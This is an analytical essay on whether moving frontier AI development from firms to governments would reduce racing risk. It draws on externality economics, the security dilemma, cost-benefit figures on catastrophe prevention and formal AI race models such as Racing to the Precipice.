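# Interstate competition and governments' incentives to race in AI

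## Why might governments share the market failure they are asked to correct?

Private firms build most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier AI. Many people fear a catastrophe from AI, meaning harm on a national or worldwide scale, including the loss of human control over the systems. They often attribute the danger to competition between the firms, which would keep the profits while most of the damage would fall on everyone else. Some of them want governments to take charge. The objection is that governments also compete over AI, for military strength and economic advantage, and may discount a catastrophe in much the same way. The rivalry between the United States and China draws the most attention.

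In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI firm Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that heads of other American AI firms backed him, and that an open letter with over 1,300 signatures from computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a slower pace. The paper also identifies an obstacle to slowing down, since each firm may expect that if it does so, a rival will press ahead. A defence ministry can reason the same way about a foreign power.

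Having custody of a frontier system means deciding how fast developers build it, how they secure it and when anyone uses it. A government can acquire custody through ownership, contract or command. A firm or a state is racing when it moves faster, or with fewer precautions, than it would if no rival could get there first.

### External costs and the usual remedy

Production and consumption often affect people who have no part in the transaction. Economists call these side effects externalities, as Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A harmful externality that is not included in the price is an external cost.

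Suppose a factory burns cheap coal, and its soot settles on the apartment building next door. The factory's owner pays for the coal and wages, but the soot lowers the rent the landlord can charge. Because the factory's owner bears only part of the total cost, the factory produces more goods and more smoke than it would if one person owned both properties. Economists call this a market failure, and the IMF's *Externalities* uses the term for any such gap between private and social costs.

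Sometimes the neighbours can settle the matter themselves. The IMF primer describes a landlord who pays a polluter to cut the smoke. Both gain as long as the payment is smaller than the extra rent and larger than the profit the polluter gives up. This works when there are two parties who can sign a contract and enforce it in court. When the smoke affects a whole city, people usually turn to the government, which can tax the smoke, order the owner to fit a filter, or take over the factory and run it more cleanly. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed the tax, set equal to the harm that others suffer.

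All of these measures depend on a government that counts the landlord's loss as well as the factory's profit. If the factory stands on a national border and the wind blows outward, the soot lands on foreigners, who have no vote in the factory's country. A tax would then reduce that country's output and jobs, while the benefit of cleaner air went abroad. The tax would be even less attractive if a foreign competitor were ready to take any orders the factory lost. A government that nationalised the factory under those conditions would have the same reasons as the private owner to leave the chimney alone.

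The worst outcomes of frontier AI, such as a pandemic that someone engineered with AI or a system that had escaped human control, would also harm other countries, like pollution from a factory on the border.

### The objection as an argument

Laid out in steps, the case against relying on governments runs as follows.

1. An actor weighs the losses that fall on it, and gives little weight to those that fall on others.
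2. A state weighs mainly the losses of its own people.
3. No authority stands above states to charge them for the rest.
4. Coming second in a decisive technology is costly.
5. So states take more risk with such a technology than the world as a whole would choose.

The argument starts from the premise that an AI firm, like a factory that pollutes, does not bear all the harm it causes. Firms can differ in how much of that harm they take into account. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, but they add that a firm that also counted some of society's losses would find it easier to hold back.

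The premise about states rests on governments answering to domestic groups, whether voters, a ruling party or an army. Alliances, trade and conscience lead governments to give some weight to foreigners' losses, and how much of a worldwide loss a state counts varies with its size and its ties to other countries. In one respect, though, governments have more reason for caution than firms. A shareholder can lose only the money invested, whereas a government that helps cause a catastrophe may lose a large part of its own population. The premise therefore supports the claim that states take too much risk, but not the claim that they take as much as firms do.

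*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard text on the absence of a higher authority over states. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued that without institutions able to make and enforce international law, a policy that rewards everyone if all cooperate may bring disaster on a state whose partners do not. States can still bargain, as the landlord and the polluter did, but they have no court to enforce the agreement. Jervis listed arrangements that partly make up for this, such as inspection, or breaking one large deal into many small ones so that a single betrayal does little harm. The absence of a higher authority therefore makes agreement harder to reach and to trust, but still possible.

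Premise 4 is the most contested. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "super". Opponents thought the country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." People now make similar claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at nearly all cognitive work, and about superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

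In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes that reaching AGI first would bring the leap in military advantage that could justify a panicked race. Even with AGI, he argues, a state could not count on destroying a nuclear-armed rival's weapons in a first strike, or on stopping every warhead sent in reply. The rival could deploy decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, and invading it would remain too dangerous. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AGI able to brainwash or extort a country's leaders. His argument also mainly concerns military advantage, and leaves room for large economic effects.

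Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, regardless of what it can do. The argument requires only that governments think coming second would do them serious harm.

Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy in the same volume, argues that competition tempts both companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. His examples come from companies. He writes that two years earlier, firms sometimes held back a finished model for many months, while outside testers now get between a few days and a few weeks. The claim about countries is an inference from their incentives.

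### Danger to others and the pull of the prize

The argument contains two separate pressures to race. The first is the hazard externality, which means that racers ignore the part of the added danger that falls on others. The second is the contest for the prize, in which each racer wants to be first and fears being second.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the leading system gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and each ignores the harm the disaster would do to the other firm and the public. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's does, which gives it a separate reason to hurry, regardless of who bears the danger. The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might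 also apply to competition between the United States and China.

An example with invented figures shows why it helps to consider the pressures separately. Suppose racing adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cause 1,000 units of harm worldwide, 200 of them in the racing state. Expected harm then rises by 10 units for the world and 2 for the state, so the hazard externality is 8 units. Suppose also that the loser forgoes whatever the winner gains from the prize.

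| | Prize of 5 | Prize of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| State counts its own share of the danger (2) | +3, so it races | +13, so it races |
| State counts the whole danger (10) | −5, so it holds back | +5, so it still races |
| The world as a whole | −10 | −10 |

With the small prize, the trouble lies in the uncounted danger, and a state that felt the full loss would stop. With the large prize, it would race even then. Only a smaller prize, a weaker fear of losing or a binding agreement with the rival would change its mind. (If racing also brought useful AI to everyone sooner, the bottom row would look less bleak.)

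Moving control of AI from firms to a government should shrink the hazard externality, because a government counts its citizens' losses while a firm counts its own. But it may also enlarge the prize for winning the race, because a government cares about military standing as well as revenue.

### Racing without hostile intent

None of this requires a state to want to attack anyone. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, explained why at the start of the nuclear age. When groups live side by side with no common authority over them, each must worry that the others will attack or dominate it. Each gathers power for its own safety, which makes the others feel less safe and prepare for the worst, so the cycle continues. Herz called this the security dilemma and thought it was as old as human society.

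Jervis made the idea more exact by observing that many of the steps that make a state safer leave other states less safe, whereas a householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any such navy could also raid foreign coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened other states whether or not Britain intended it to.

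He compared the position of states with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters catch the stag if all of them stay at their posts and lose it if one runs after a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag but will chase the rabbit if he expects the others to. This is a trust game, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does but races if it expects a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Reassurance may be enough to end a race in a trust game, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, it is useless unless something also changes the rewards.

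A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how easily officials can end up playing the harsher game. It compared the results if Britain alone, Russia alone or both built a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not consider the case in which neither built.

The dilemma is less severe when a state could survive a rival's gain, because it can then wait to see what the rival does. It also eases when defence is easier than attack, and when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes that distinction difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Kreps collection, observe that AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. Sarah Kreps adds that outsiders cannot track progress by counting, as they can with missiles, because it lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters.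 A government that builds a powerful system only to protect its power grid from hackers may therefore look, from abroad, like one preparing to hack other countries' grids.

Kreps argues that if uncertainty makes rivals dangerous, a quick and visible advance to AGI might be safer than a long and murky one. Her proposal depends on governments being able to observe one another's test results and the scale of their training runs, and she admits that a state that disclosed this information while its rival hid it could end up at a disadvantage. The collection's editors contrast her view with that of Brundage, who sees speed itself as a risk. He also wants rivals to be able to check on one another, but his purpose is to verify that they keep to common safety and security standards.

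Some rivals are motivated by more than fear. Jervis thought that British leaders in the 1930s, mindful of how the First World War had begun, believed Hitler had limited grievances, and that the policy they based on this belief helped to destroy Europe. Racing may be prudent for any one state, but the objection concerns what happens when several states race.

### Solved or shifted

If rivalry distorts governments' incentives, even an honest and competent government will run too much risk while it has a competitor to fear, and will grow more careful once it has none. Many other reasons for distrusting governments would apply even to a country without foreign rivals. A ministry may lack engineers who understand what they are regulating, or officials may take bribes. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that intervention in AI could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

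Having governments take over AI development from firms solves the problem if it lowers the total risk to the world. If the total stays the same and only the risk-taker changes, it shifts the problem. The total includes how rivals respond, so if one government slows its laboratories and another speeds up enough to cancel the gain, the risk has moved abroad. A takeover could also solve only part of the problem, or increase the total risk. Governments should be compared with firms as they behave now, under the same foreign competition, because a government can fall well short of what the world would choose and still do better than firms do.

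## How much of a worldwide catastrophe does one government count as its own loss?

An AI firm that caused a worldwide catastrophe could not pay for the damage. A court can order a company to compensate its victims, but once the company has handed over everything it owns, the remaining victims get nothing. Limited liability means the shareholders don't have to make up the shortfall. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for an injurer with too few assets to pay. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that wealthy firms can be judgment-proof too, although for them it matters only when the damage is very large. A judgment-proof firm has less to lose than the law assumes, so it has less reason to take care.

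Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this effect. One of them, on drilling companies, also found that compulsory insurance can help. Insurers charge more for greater risks, so a firm has a reason to reduce the danger even if it could never pay for the disaster. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to cover unless the law requires it.

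The cap applies to what the firm can lose as a business. Its executives and shareholders would die too in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and some of them may run the firm with that in mind.

### The firm, the country and the world

US agencies that write safety rules put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, using evidence such as the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,200 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $12 million to save one life on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report official figures for 2021 of $11.8 million to $12.2 million. Adjusting for the rise in prices and incomes since then gives roughly $13 million.

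At $13 million per life, the lives of the 340 million people in the United States are worth about $4,400 trillion. That is about 3,200 times the most that an AI developer worth $1.4 trillion can lose. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, the country's loss would still be about 1,700 times as large.

Nobody could pay $4.4 quadrillion, which is about 150 years of American output. The method suits small changes in risk, so it makes more sense to ask what each party would pay to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

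| Who decides | Loss counted | Most it would pay to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | $1.4 trillion | $1.4 billion |
| United States | $4.4 quadrillion | $4.4 trillion |
| World, with every life at the American price | $107 quadrillion | $107 trillion |

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a US government that counted only its own citizens would leave out about 96% of the deaths. It would turn down a $10 trillion precaution even though the world as a whole would gain from it. But it would accept a $100 billion precaution that the firm would refuse. A country of 5 million people that put the same dollar value on a life would pay less, up to $65 billion, but that is still 46 times as much as the firm would pay.

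On these figures, the US government would take any precaution that cost between $1.4 billion and $4.4 trillion, while the firm would not. But taking a precaution may also mean falling behind a rival, and a government may count that as a much larger loss than a firm does.

### Can self-interest justify enough caution?

A government that cared only about its own people would still have ample reason to be careful with AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much a purely selfish society should spend to lower the risk. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He then models AI as a one-time chance that everyone dies at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then, society divides its income between consumption and safety, and it should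 increase safety spending until another dollar spent on safety would do only as much good as a dollar of consumption.

If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition is:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when society spends 1% more on safety, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a life at $10 million and divides by average American consumption of $56,000 a year, which makes *V* about 180. With a risk of 1% and a cautious guess of 0.01 for *η*, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income on safety.

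In the full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less, and no amount of spending can eliminate it. The baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. With these values, society should spend 15.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. These calculations exclude the value of future generations. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, the share rises to 29.5%.

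Since nobody knows the right inputs, he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. On average, the model justified spending 8.1% of GDP. About two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1%, but a third gave zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, a 0.1% risk would be too small to justify any spending.

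Jones assumes that someone will develop AI in any case, so his figures concern only spending on safety, not the pace of development. In an earlier paper, he found that the risk a society should accept for AI's benefits could be fairly large if AI also helped people live longer. A selfish government could follow both papers by spending heavily on safety while hurrying to build AI.

His model also has no foreign rival. If a government can make only its own country's laboratories safer, and most of the danger comes from laboratories abroad, its spending can remove a smaller share of the risk. That share is 50% in the baseline. At 20%, the best level of spending falls to 5.9% of GDP, and at 10% it falls to zero. Danger from abroad can therefore weaken a selfish government's case for spending on safety at home, unless the research also makes rivals' systems safer.

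Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of one at 17% or more over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. They then propose a package of measures, including vaccine prototypes, better monitoring for new diseases, steps to prevent nuclear war and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

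1. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

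The package passes the test even with these unfavourable inputs. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. But the result depends on the size of the reduction, which is their own judgement. With the cautious values for everything else, the benefit would be less than the cost if the package lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

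The paper also allows at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, compared with about $300 billion for measures against pandemics, and it does not test the AI spending separately. It therefore supports preparing for catastrophes in general more strongly than it supports any particular AI policy.

The same method shows when national self-interest is not enough to justify a measure. Shulman and Thornley imagine one that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious figures, it would be worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would not pay for it alone. If every life in the world were valued at the same dollar amount, it would be worth about $18 trillion. Countries that split the bill would each have reason to join.

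### Why governments may spend less

Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States seriously underspends on preventing catastrophes. The only public money for AI safety research they mention is $20 million in National Science Foundation grants, announced in 2023. Total public spending may be higher, but it would have to be more than 10,000 times that amount to reach 1% of American GDP.

Indifference to foreigners cannot explain such a shortfall, because both calculations leave foreigners out. A government that spends too little to protect its own citizens must have some other reason, which might apply even without a foreign rival. For example, it may doubt the danger. In Jones's baseline, a government that put the risk from AI at 0.1% would be right to spend nothing.

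Doubt about the risk is a weaker excuse for neglecting pandemics, which have already happened. Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic like Covid-19 by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year to the United States. Their pandemic measures would cost less than that. If governments neglect a familiar danger to their own voters, they may also fail to act against an AI catastrophe, even if they have a large stake in avoiding one.

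Another possible reason is that safety research in one country can protect people in others, so each government may wait for someone else to fund it.

Short terms in office probably make matters worse. An American president serves four years, or eight if re-elected. In the cautious version of the calculation above, the government pays at the start and the benefit comes ten years later, after that president has left office. If the danger were instead spread evenly over the decade, about 40% of it would fall within one four-year term. A president who cared only about disasters during that term would ignore about 60% of the benefit.

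That is a much smaller discount than leaving out 96% of humanity. It may matter more that leaders get little credit for prevention, since voters notice a tax or a delayed product but rarely thank anyone for a disaster that did not happen. Rulers who do not face elections can plan further ahead, but they may answer to fewer of the people who would die. If dangerous AI arrived within a few years, short terms would matter less, because the leaders who took the risk would still be in office to face the result.

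Leaders may not be careful even when they are in immediate danger themselves. Shulman and Thornley observe that nuclear war would probably devastate all sides, but that leaders often have selfish reasons for brinkmanship and may behave irrationally under pressure.

### How governments have treated harm to foreigners

American climate policy is a rare case in which a government put a price on harm abroad and later stopped counting it. The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the damage from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Under Barack Obama, federal agencies counted damage worldwide and put the central figure at about $50 a tonne for emissions in 2020. Donald Trump's first administration counted only damage within the United States and used figures of about $1 to $7. Joe Biden's administration resumed counting worldwide damage, first at $51 and then, in the Environmental Protection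 Agency's 2023 estimate, at about $190.

In January 2025, Trump disbanded the interagency group that had produced the estimates and told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider dropping the figure. In May 2025, the White House told agencies not to put a price on these emissions unless a law plainly required it.

Leaving out foreigners explains only part of these changes. The $1 figure also used a discount rate of 7%, which gives much less weight to damage decades ahead, while the $190 figure used newer research and a rate of about 2%. The fairest comparison is at 3%, where the domestic figure was about $7 and the worldwide one about $50. By that measure, the government ignored roughly six-sevenths of the damage when it stopped counting harm abroad. Shulman and Thornley point out that including foreigners can change decisions on power plants, fuel efficiency and climate agreements.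 A government therefore partly chooses how much of the damage to count, and an election can reverse that choice.

River pollution is evidence of how much governments count harm to other countries in practice, rather than in official estimates, because a country upstream can let its sewage flow across the border and leave the neighbour to deal with it. Sigman, in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers*, used data from United Nations monitoring stations to compare pollution in international and domestic rivers. One of her measures was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes use as they break down sewage and similar waste. Grant and Langpap (2026), in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, summarise her result as 40% more pollution where rivers leave a country.

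Sigman warned that her estimates changed when she allowed for fixed differences between countries, so some of the gap may reflect which countries have international rivers. The choice of monitoring stations could also distort the result. In her follow-up, *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (2002), 96 of the 291 stations that measured this kind of pollution were on rivers that crossed or formed a border, and most of those she could use were in Europe. She noted that upstream countries have an incentive to report their cleaner water, which would hide some of the effect. She also found some evidence that countries pollute slightly less when they trade more with the neighbour downstream.

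In *Damming the Commons*, Olmstead and Sigman (2015) found more dams in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country than in other parts of the same river basin. They mapped 4,594 dams across 381 major basins, divided the basins into 2,725 areas that each lay within one country, and allowed for differences between countries. In some of their estimates, the effect was weaker right beside the border, where the neighbour may share in a dam's benefits as well as its costs. They found only suggestive evidence that treaties and international funding reduced the effect.

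Olmstead and Sigman think a government is more likely to build a dam when another country bears some of the harm, because the dam then seems more worthwhile. They do not think governments look for places from which to export harm. A government could likewise approve a risky AI project because it seems more worthwhile when other countries bear some of the risk.

A higher authority does not always stop governments from neglecting the harm they do to their neighbors. Grant and Langpap studied rivers that flow between American states, where federal law sets national goals for clean water but leaves most enforcement to the states. They used randomly placed monitoring sites, so the states could not choose the cleanest spots. Water quality was 3.5% worse near where a river left a state than further inside it, and oversight of polluting firms was 38% worse. Local environmental groups offset 6% to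 40% of the gap, depending on the measure. Grant and Langpap also cite research finding that making upstream officials in China more accountable reduced pollution at provincial borders. A central authority seems to help most when it holds the upstream government responsible for the harm.

### Harm abroad and harm to everyone

When a country harms a river it shares with others, it keeps the benefit while most of the harm flows across the border. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so every emitter suffers some of the damage. An AI catastrophe that killed most of humanity would probably hit the country responsible about as hard as any other, so the river studies probably overstate how far a government would ignore such a danger.

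A government may expect some AI harms to stay abroad. It might build a hacking system for use only against foreign networks, or try out an autonomous weapon in someone else's war, much as nuclear powers tested bombs far from most of their own voters. If the system failed and killed foreign civilians, the state that built it might lose very little. National self-interest does little to protect those people, and the 3,200-fold difference between a country's stake and a firm's would not apply.

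Countries tend to do too little about climate change even when they expect to suffer from it, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. The same problem arises with any AI precaution that costs a country more than the precaution is worth to it, but less than it is worth to the world. But the death of a country's whole population would be such a large loss that many precautions would be worth their cost even to a government that counted only its own country's losses.

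How much of a worldwide catastrophe a government counts as its own loss depends on whether officials recognise that the danger is shared. A government may expect a cyberweapon to stay inside the enemy's networks, or believe it could close its borders and wait out an engineered plague. It would then treat a threat to its own people as a problem for foreigners, and take too few precautions even by its own standards.

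## What happens to safety when the racers are states instead of firms?

If governments took charge of frontier AI, a handful of firms might become two national projects. With fewer competitors, each would have less reason to cut corners on safety. But a government might also fear losing to a rival state more than a firm fears losing to another firm, and so have more reason to cut them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race, including both the number of racers and how badly each wants to beat the others. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models build on it.

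### How the race works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

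A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. A weaker rival with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3 scores 0.4, so it wins, with a 70% risk of disaster. If *µ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that skipping precautions rarely changes the order, but if *µ* is close to zero, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A firm might have low enmity because coming first brings only a modest advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy it depends on, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests.

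Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They begin with the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A laboratory can be in that position if it knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

1. Its score rises by *ε*, which raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*.
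2. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and the team gains *e* if that AI is its own and not a rival's. The extra chance of winning is therefore worth *εse*/*µ*.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The cost is *ε*/*n*.
4. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*.

Rearranging gives the level of safety that every team chooses:

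*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

The risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. More racers make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster by being reckless, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. Enmity (*e*) and the number of racers (*n*) appear only as a product, so doubling either one raises the risk by the same amount.

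If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. Strong teams can be careful and still probably win, so the danger comes from weak teams.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level *s* depends on the gap *Δ* between it and the runner-up. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety level to *s* − *Δ*, which is also what winning that way would be worth to it. Letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two values are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to compete. A leader whose gap is larger than *e* can choose complete safety.

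Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the total risk:

- When teams know only their own capability, it is 1 − *nµ* / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], as long as *µ* is no larger than *en* − *e* + 1.
- When they know everyone's, it is 1 − *µ* / [*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*µ* − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup> / [*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*<sup>*n*</sup>], as long as *µ* is at least *e*.

### Five firms become two states

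Suppose *µ* is 1 and five firms with an enmity of 0.4 are racing. Governments then take control, leaving two states in the race. The figures are invented, so the direction of the changes matters more than the percentages.

| What the racers know | Five firms, enmity 0.4 | Two states, enmity 1 | Two states, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 68.0% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
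| Everyone's | 60.3% | 66.7% | 41.7% |

In the top row, moving custody from five firms to two states doesn't change the risk if the states' enmity is 1, because 5 × 0.4 and 2 × 1 both equal 2. The move lowers the risk only if enmity rises by a factor of less than 2.5, the factor by which the number of racers falls.

The break-even point differs in the other rows. If the racers know only their own capability, enmity would have to rise by a factor of 2.7 before the two states became as dangerous as the firms. That would take it to 1.08, which is outside the model's range, so the states always do at least slightly better. If the racers know everyone's capability, the factor is about 2.1. The average gap between the best two racers is 1/6 with five racers and 1/3 with two, so a takeover doubles the gap, and doubling enmity roughly cancels the benefit.

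A takeover might also change how much the racers know about one another's capability, because governments tend to classify the kind of results that firms advertise. If the firms could judge one another's capability but the states could not, a takeover would lower the risk only from 60.3% to 55.6% at a state enmity of 0.5. If the states were as open as the firms, the risk would fall to 41.7%.

States can have less enmity than firms. Enmity is what a racer loses when a rival wins, divided by what it loses in a disaster. A firm worth 100 that would be worth 20 in second place and nothing after a disaster has an enmity of 0.8, because it would lose 80 to a rival and 100 to a disaster. A country that would lose 150 by coming second and 1,000 in a disaster has an enmity of only 0.15. If no racer knew anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster would be 75% with five such firms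 and zero with two such countries. If each racer knew only its own capability, the risk would be 80% with the firms and 42% with the countries.

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a government with an enmity of 1 considers losing the race as bad as extinction. Few governments would say so openly. But a government that expected the disaster to do most of its damage abroad would have less to lose from it, so its enmity would be higher.

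### What rivals know about each other

In the model, the race is safest, or tied for safest, when no racer knows anyone's capability, including its own. If racers already know their own capability, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. With two states, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk is 33% if they know only their own capability and 42% if they also know each other's. States that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both are weak. That happens less often than the two being close in capability, which is when states that know each other's capability take large risks.

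Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, although research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to two states whose scores only change the odds. With scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. If *m* is 1, a state that is ahead by half a point wins about 62% of the time. If *m* is 10, it wins more than 99% of the time. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners buys little, so both states are careful. The risk generally grows as the race becomes more decisive.

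Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states run less risk when they know each other's capability than when they know only their own, unless the race is very decisive. In their worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes more dangerous when *m* reaches about 6, at which point an advantage of half a point wins about 95% of the time. Their result supports proposals, such as Sarah Kreps's, for rival governments to let each other see their progress, but only if a small advantage does not decide the race. If it does, two governments that discover they are level have a strong reason to drop their precautions.

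They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving they had them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness had a similar effect in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the Americans saw that they were close behind. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases are better evidence that beliefs about a rival make governments hurry than that such beliefs make them drop precautions.

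### Unequal rivals, and other complications

Every team in *Racing to the Precipice* has the same enmity and the same chance of being capable, and all of them choose their level of safety once, simultaneously. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmity above 1, which would describe a racer that prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. Putting an enmity of 1.5 into their formula for two states that know neither their own capability nor each other's gives a 67% risk of disaster.

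The model also assumes that safety slows every team by the same amount. Governments might be better at safety than firms because they have long experience of guarding dangerous facilities, or they might be worse at it because they have trouble hiring AI researchers. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, cutting corners would gain half as much, and the risk for two states with an enmity of 1 that know neither their own capability nor each other's would fall from 50% to zero. If each unit of safety reduced speed by two units, the risk would rise to 75%. A difference in skill at safety could therefore matter as much as the number of racers.

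In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality both sides would test powerful systems before either won. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that when the loser's precautions matter too, each state takes fewer precautions, because the benefit of its caution depends partly on what the other does. If both sides' precautions count equally, two states with an enmity of 1 that know neither side's capability face a 75% risk of disaster instead of 50%.

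In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) drop the assumption that everyone chooses only once. Two states learn about a technology, and in each period each state has a fixed chance of moving up one of three levels of knowledge to the next. In every period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, so waiting is safer, but the rival may deploy first. The payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing, and −1 for both states if there is a disaster.

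A state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If enmity is high and the weaker state's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, it risks deploying a system before it understands what it has built. Once it catches up, it can compete with a safer version. If enmity is only moderate, or the weaker state is too far behind to have much chance, it waits, and the danger grows as it closes the gap. Measures that hold a rival back, such as export controls on chips, could therefore make the rival more reckless or persuade it to give up, depending on how far behind it ends up.

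Stafford and colleagues hesitate to recommend manipulating the gap between the racers, and suggest that building trust might work better. In their model, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

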